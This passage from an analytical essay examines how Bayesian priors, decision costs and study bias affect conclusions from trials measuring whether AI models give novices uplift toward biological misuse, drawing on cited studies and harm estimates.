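| 1% | 82% | 71% | 98% |
| 5% | 36% | 37% | 82% |
| 10% | 12% | 14% | 52% |

A skeptic about uplift should end up fairly confident of a doubling if they think novices almost never succeed unaided, but should not change their mind at all if they think one in ten does. No one in the internet-only group succeeded, which favours the lower base rates but does not rule out 10%. Adding participants to that group would therefore do more to settle this disagreement than further argument about the prior for uplift.

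The prior's influence also depends on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. Under a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the posterior means are 18.2% with AI and 4.5% without, a ratio of 4. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common default, the means are 16.7% and 2.4%, a ratio of 7. The difference between the means hardly changes, at 13.6 percentage points under the uniform prior and 14.3 under the Jeffreys prior. A study like this can therefore inform a safety team whose threshold is in percentage points, but if the threshold is a ratio, the result depends mostly on the team's choice of prior.

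*Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* makes the same case for risk differences, which stay well defined when nobody has the outcome, but notes that they have low statistical power when events are rare. The form of the model can matter even when the data and the scale stay the same. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* compares ways of estimating a risk ratio when nobody in the treated group has the outcome. Bayesian regression gave misleadingly narrow intervals near zero, because a ratio of zero corresponds to a coefficient of minus infinity. The paper prefers to put priors directly on the two proportions.

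In a misuse study, replacing the base rate of zero with an upper limit sounds cautious but makes the result more reassuring, because the more novices are assumed to succeed on their own, the less the AI seems to add. According to the "rule of three", if nobody among n people succeeds, the 95% upper limit for the success rate is about 3/n. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that only two of the common non-informative priors agree with this rule, one of them the uniform prior. For 20 people the limit is 15%, the same as the AI group's success rate in this example, so an analyst who used it as the base rate would find no uplift. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that conservative bounds of this kind can backfire when they feed into a later decision, and recommend using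 the full posterior.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Readers who disagree about the probability of uplift may still agree about what to do. Suppose that a safeguard costs K a year whether or not the model gives material uplift, and prevents harm worth B a year if it does. Adding the safeguard is worthwhile on average if

probability of material uplift > K ÷ B

When the harm is much larger than the cost, this is a low bar.

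Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rough figure for the harm from an AI system that lets an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that the system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage.

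A gain of 10 percentage points over the laboratory trial's 6.6% base rate is an odds ratio of 2.8. The posterior probability of such a gain, based on that trial, is 0.7% for the skeptic, 3% for the neutral reader and 11% for the enthusiast. Suppose the safeguard would prevent half of Righetti's $100 billion.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Worth adding if the probability exceeds | Skeptic | Neutral | Enthusiast |
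|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.4% | Add | Add | Add |
| $1 billion | 2% | Do not add | Add | Add |
| $10 billion | 20% | Do not add | Do not add | Do not add |

The enthusiast's probability is about 14 times the skeptic's, yet they disagree only about the safeguard that costs $1 billion. For the other two safeguards, paying for more participants would be worthwhile only if the results could move either one's probability across the decision threshold.

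For the $1 billion safeguard, the team can look for the prior at which the decision changes. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes a shortcut of this kind for samples with no successes, in which the analyst asks an expert only whether certain borderline priors are plausible. If it has the same spread as the standard priors, the borderline prior here is centred on an odds ratio of 1.4. The team then has to agree only on whether its best guess before the trial was above or below 1.4, rather than on a complete prior. Most of the forecasting panel's answers suggest that the guess should have been above 1.4.

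This example is highly simplified. It counts no harm from a gain of 9 points and no additional harm from a gain of 20, and it assumes that a gain in the trial's core tasks would carry over to making influenza. The trial did not test help with planning an attack, which is part of Righetti's scenario. His estimates are also very uncertain. He expects such a system to lead to 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Median figures from the experts and forecasters who reviewed the work imply about half as many additional deaths. Halving the harm doubles the threshold for the cheapest safeguard to 0.8%, and the skeptic would then narrowly decide against it. For a decision like this, uncertainty about the size of the harm can matter as much as the choice of prior for uplift.

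The harm from a mistake also depends on whether the developer can reverse it. METR points out in its post that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers if a later trial finds a problem. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, so wrongly assuming no uplift does far more harm, and a lower probability of uplift should be enough to justify caution.

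Medical stopping rules do not transfer directly to these decisions. In another of Fayers and colleagues' examples, 300 deaths are split almost equally between the groups. They recommend ending the trial, although there is still a 36% chance of a worthwhile benefit under the enthusiastic prior. That may be reasonable when stopping risks missing a modest improvement in survival and continuing would put patients through toxic treatment. It would be hard to justify ending tests of an AI model that still had a 36% chance of materially helping attackers.

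### What a prior on the effect cannot repair

All of the posteriors so far describe the effect in the study. A decision depends on the effect for the people, tasks and AI models that matter outside the study, and that effect can differ from the study's estimate even when the estimate is precise.

The participants may be unusual. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the 127 people who took a test of non-verbal reasoning scored about 115 on average, one standard deviation above the population norm of 100. Scoring one standard deviation higher on that test was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, so a less able group would probably have had a lower base rate. It is unclear whether the uplift would also have been different. The estimated effect of AI hardly varied with the score, but the interval for that comparison ran from 0.39 to 2.27.

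Some people also used the models badly or very little. Participants in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, but total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). The organisers also barred them from studying or using the AI models outside the four-hour sessions, a limit an attacker would not face. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often beat the novices they were assisting. Both studies estimate the effect of giving people access to the models, which may be much smaller than the effect of using them skilfully.

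The tasks were also substitutes for a real project. Hong and colleagues presented the steps as separate exercises, so participants never had to carry their own material from one step to the next. They also made the DNA assembly simpler than in practice. It isn't obvious which way this biases the measured uplift. Help with individual steps might matter less in a longer project that can fail in many other ways, or it might matter more because there are more problems to ask about. The models also became outdated quickly. Righetti, writing for METR, counted four new frontier models launched during the trial.

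Changing the prior for uplift does nothing about any of this, because the problem lies in the assumption that the study's estimate is centred on the effect of interest. The model has to include the bias explicitly:

study's estimate = effect of interest + bias + sampling error

The bias also needs a prior. If that prior is centred on zero, its variance adds to the sampling variance. A standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, for example, implies a 95% probability that the bias changes the odds ratio by less than a factor of 2.7. For the laboratory trial, this prior raises the variance from 0.478 to 0.728, the enthusiast's probability of at least a doubling from 30% to 42%, and the skeptic's from 4% to 6%. If both also believe that poor use of the models made the measured odds ratio about 26% too low (a bias of −0.3 on the log scale), the probabilities rise to 50% and 10%, so the null result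 is much less reassuring once the model allows for bias.

Adding participants reduces sampling error but not bias. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, the precision of the data cannot exceed 1/0.5², or 4, however large the trial. The prior weight then cannot fall below 2.345/6.345, or 0.37, and the enthusiast's odds ratio stays at least 49% above the skeptic's. The figure of 780 participants assumes an unbiased study. If the standard deviation of the bias is more than about 0.3, no number of participants will bring the two readers' odds ratios within 20% of each other.

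Held and colleagues mention doubling the variance of the estimate as a simpler way to allow for doubts about the model. Doing this with Zhang and colleagues' result lowers the skeptic's chance of a twofold uplift only from 99% to 91%. But the variance of a very large study is still very small after doubling, so the rule understates any bias that does not shrink as the study grows. A fixed allowance makes more sense for bias from proxy tasks and outdated models.

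Choosing that allowance is difficult because a study's data give information only about the sum of the effect and the bias, so the analyst's assumption about the bias goes almost directly into the answer. Other experiments can measure parts of the bias. Researchers could randomly assign some of the AI group to receive much more training in using the models, which Hong and colleagues suggest for future studies, and see how much the uplift grows. They could also repeat one task in a simplified and a realistic form. In a field with so few trials, such an experiment may be more useful than having several hundred extra participants do the original tasks.

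### Whether every study becomes inconclusive

A critic may object that an analyst who can add priors freely can declare any study too sparse. This is mathematically correct, and Matthews concedes that a restrictive enough prior can dismiss even the most compelling evidence. A developer that disliked Zhang and colleagues' result could add a prior that puts nearly all its weight on chatbots not helping people answer questions, and then announce that reasonable readers disagree.

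He answers by requiring challengers to be fair-minded. A skeptic may think no effect is most likely but must allow some chance of a real one, and an advocate must accept some upper bound on the effect. This doesn't specify how large that chance must be, and people with a stake in the result will choose whatever suits them. Setting the priors before the study, as the CHART investigators did, protects better against this. If the priors are set later, the analyst can report the prior at which the conclusion changes and let readers decide whether it is credible.

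A broad set of priors also has a cost that the analyst can calculate in advance. For two priors with the same precision and centres a distance Δ apart, the number of successes needed to bring their odds ratios within 20% is about

4 × prior precision × (Δ ÷ 0.182 − 1)

Doubling the distance between the standard skeptic and enthusiast raises the number of successes required from 46 to about 101. Keeping the original distance but halving the standard deviation of both priors, which makes each reader harder to persuade, raises it to about 183. These are large numbers for a laboratory study, but enough data will always bring readers with any fixed set of such priors into agreement. Zhang and colleagues' result already convinces the standard skeptic.

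The objection is stronger when it concerns bias. If one side insists on a wide allowance for unrepresentative participants or unrealistic tasks, no amount of data from the same design can overcome it, because those data alone cannot show whether the allowance is too wide or too narrow. People who disagree about bias need a different experiment, and should say before it starts what result would make them reduce the allowance.
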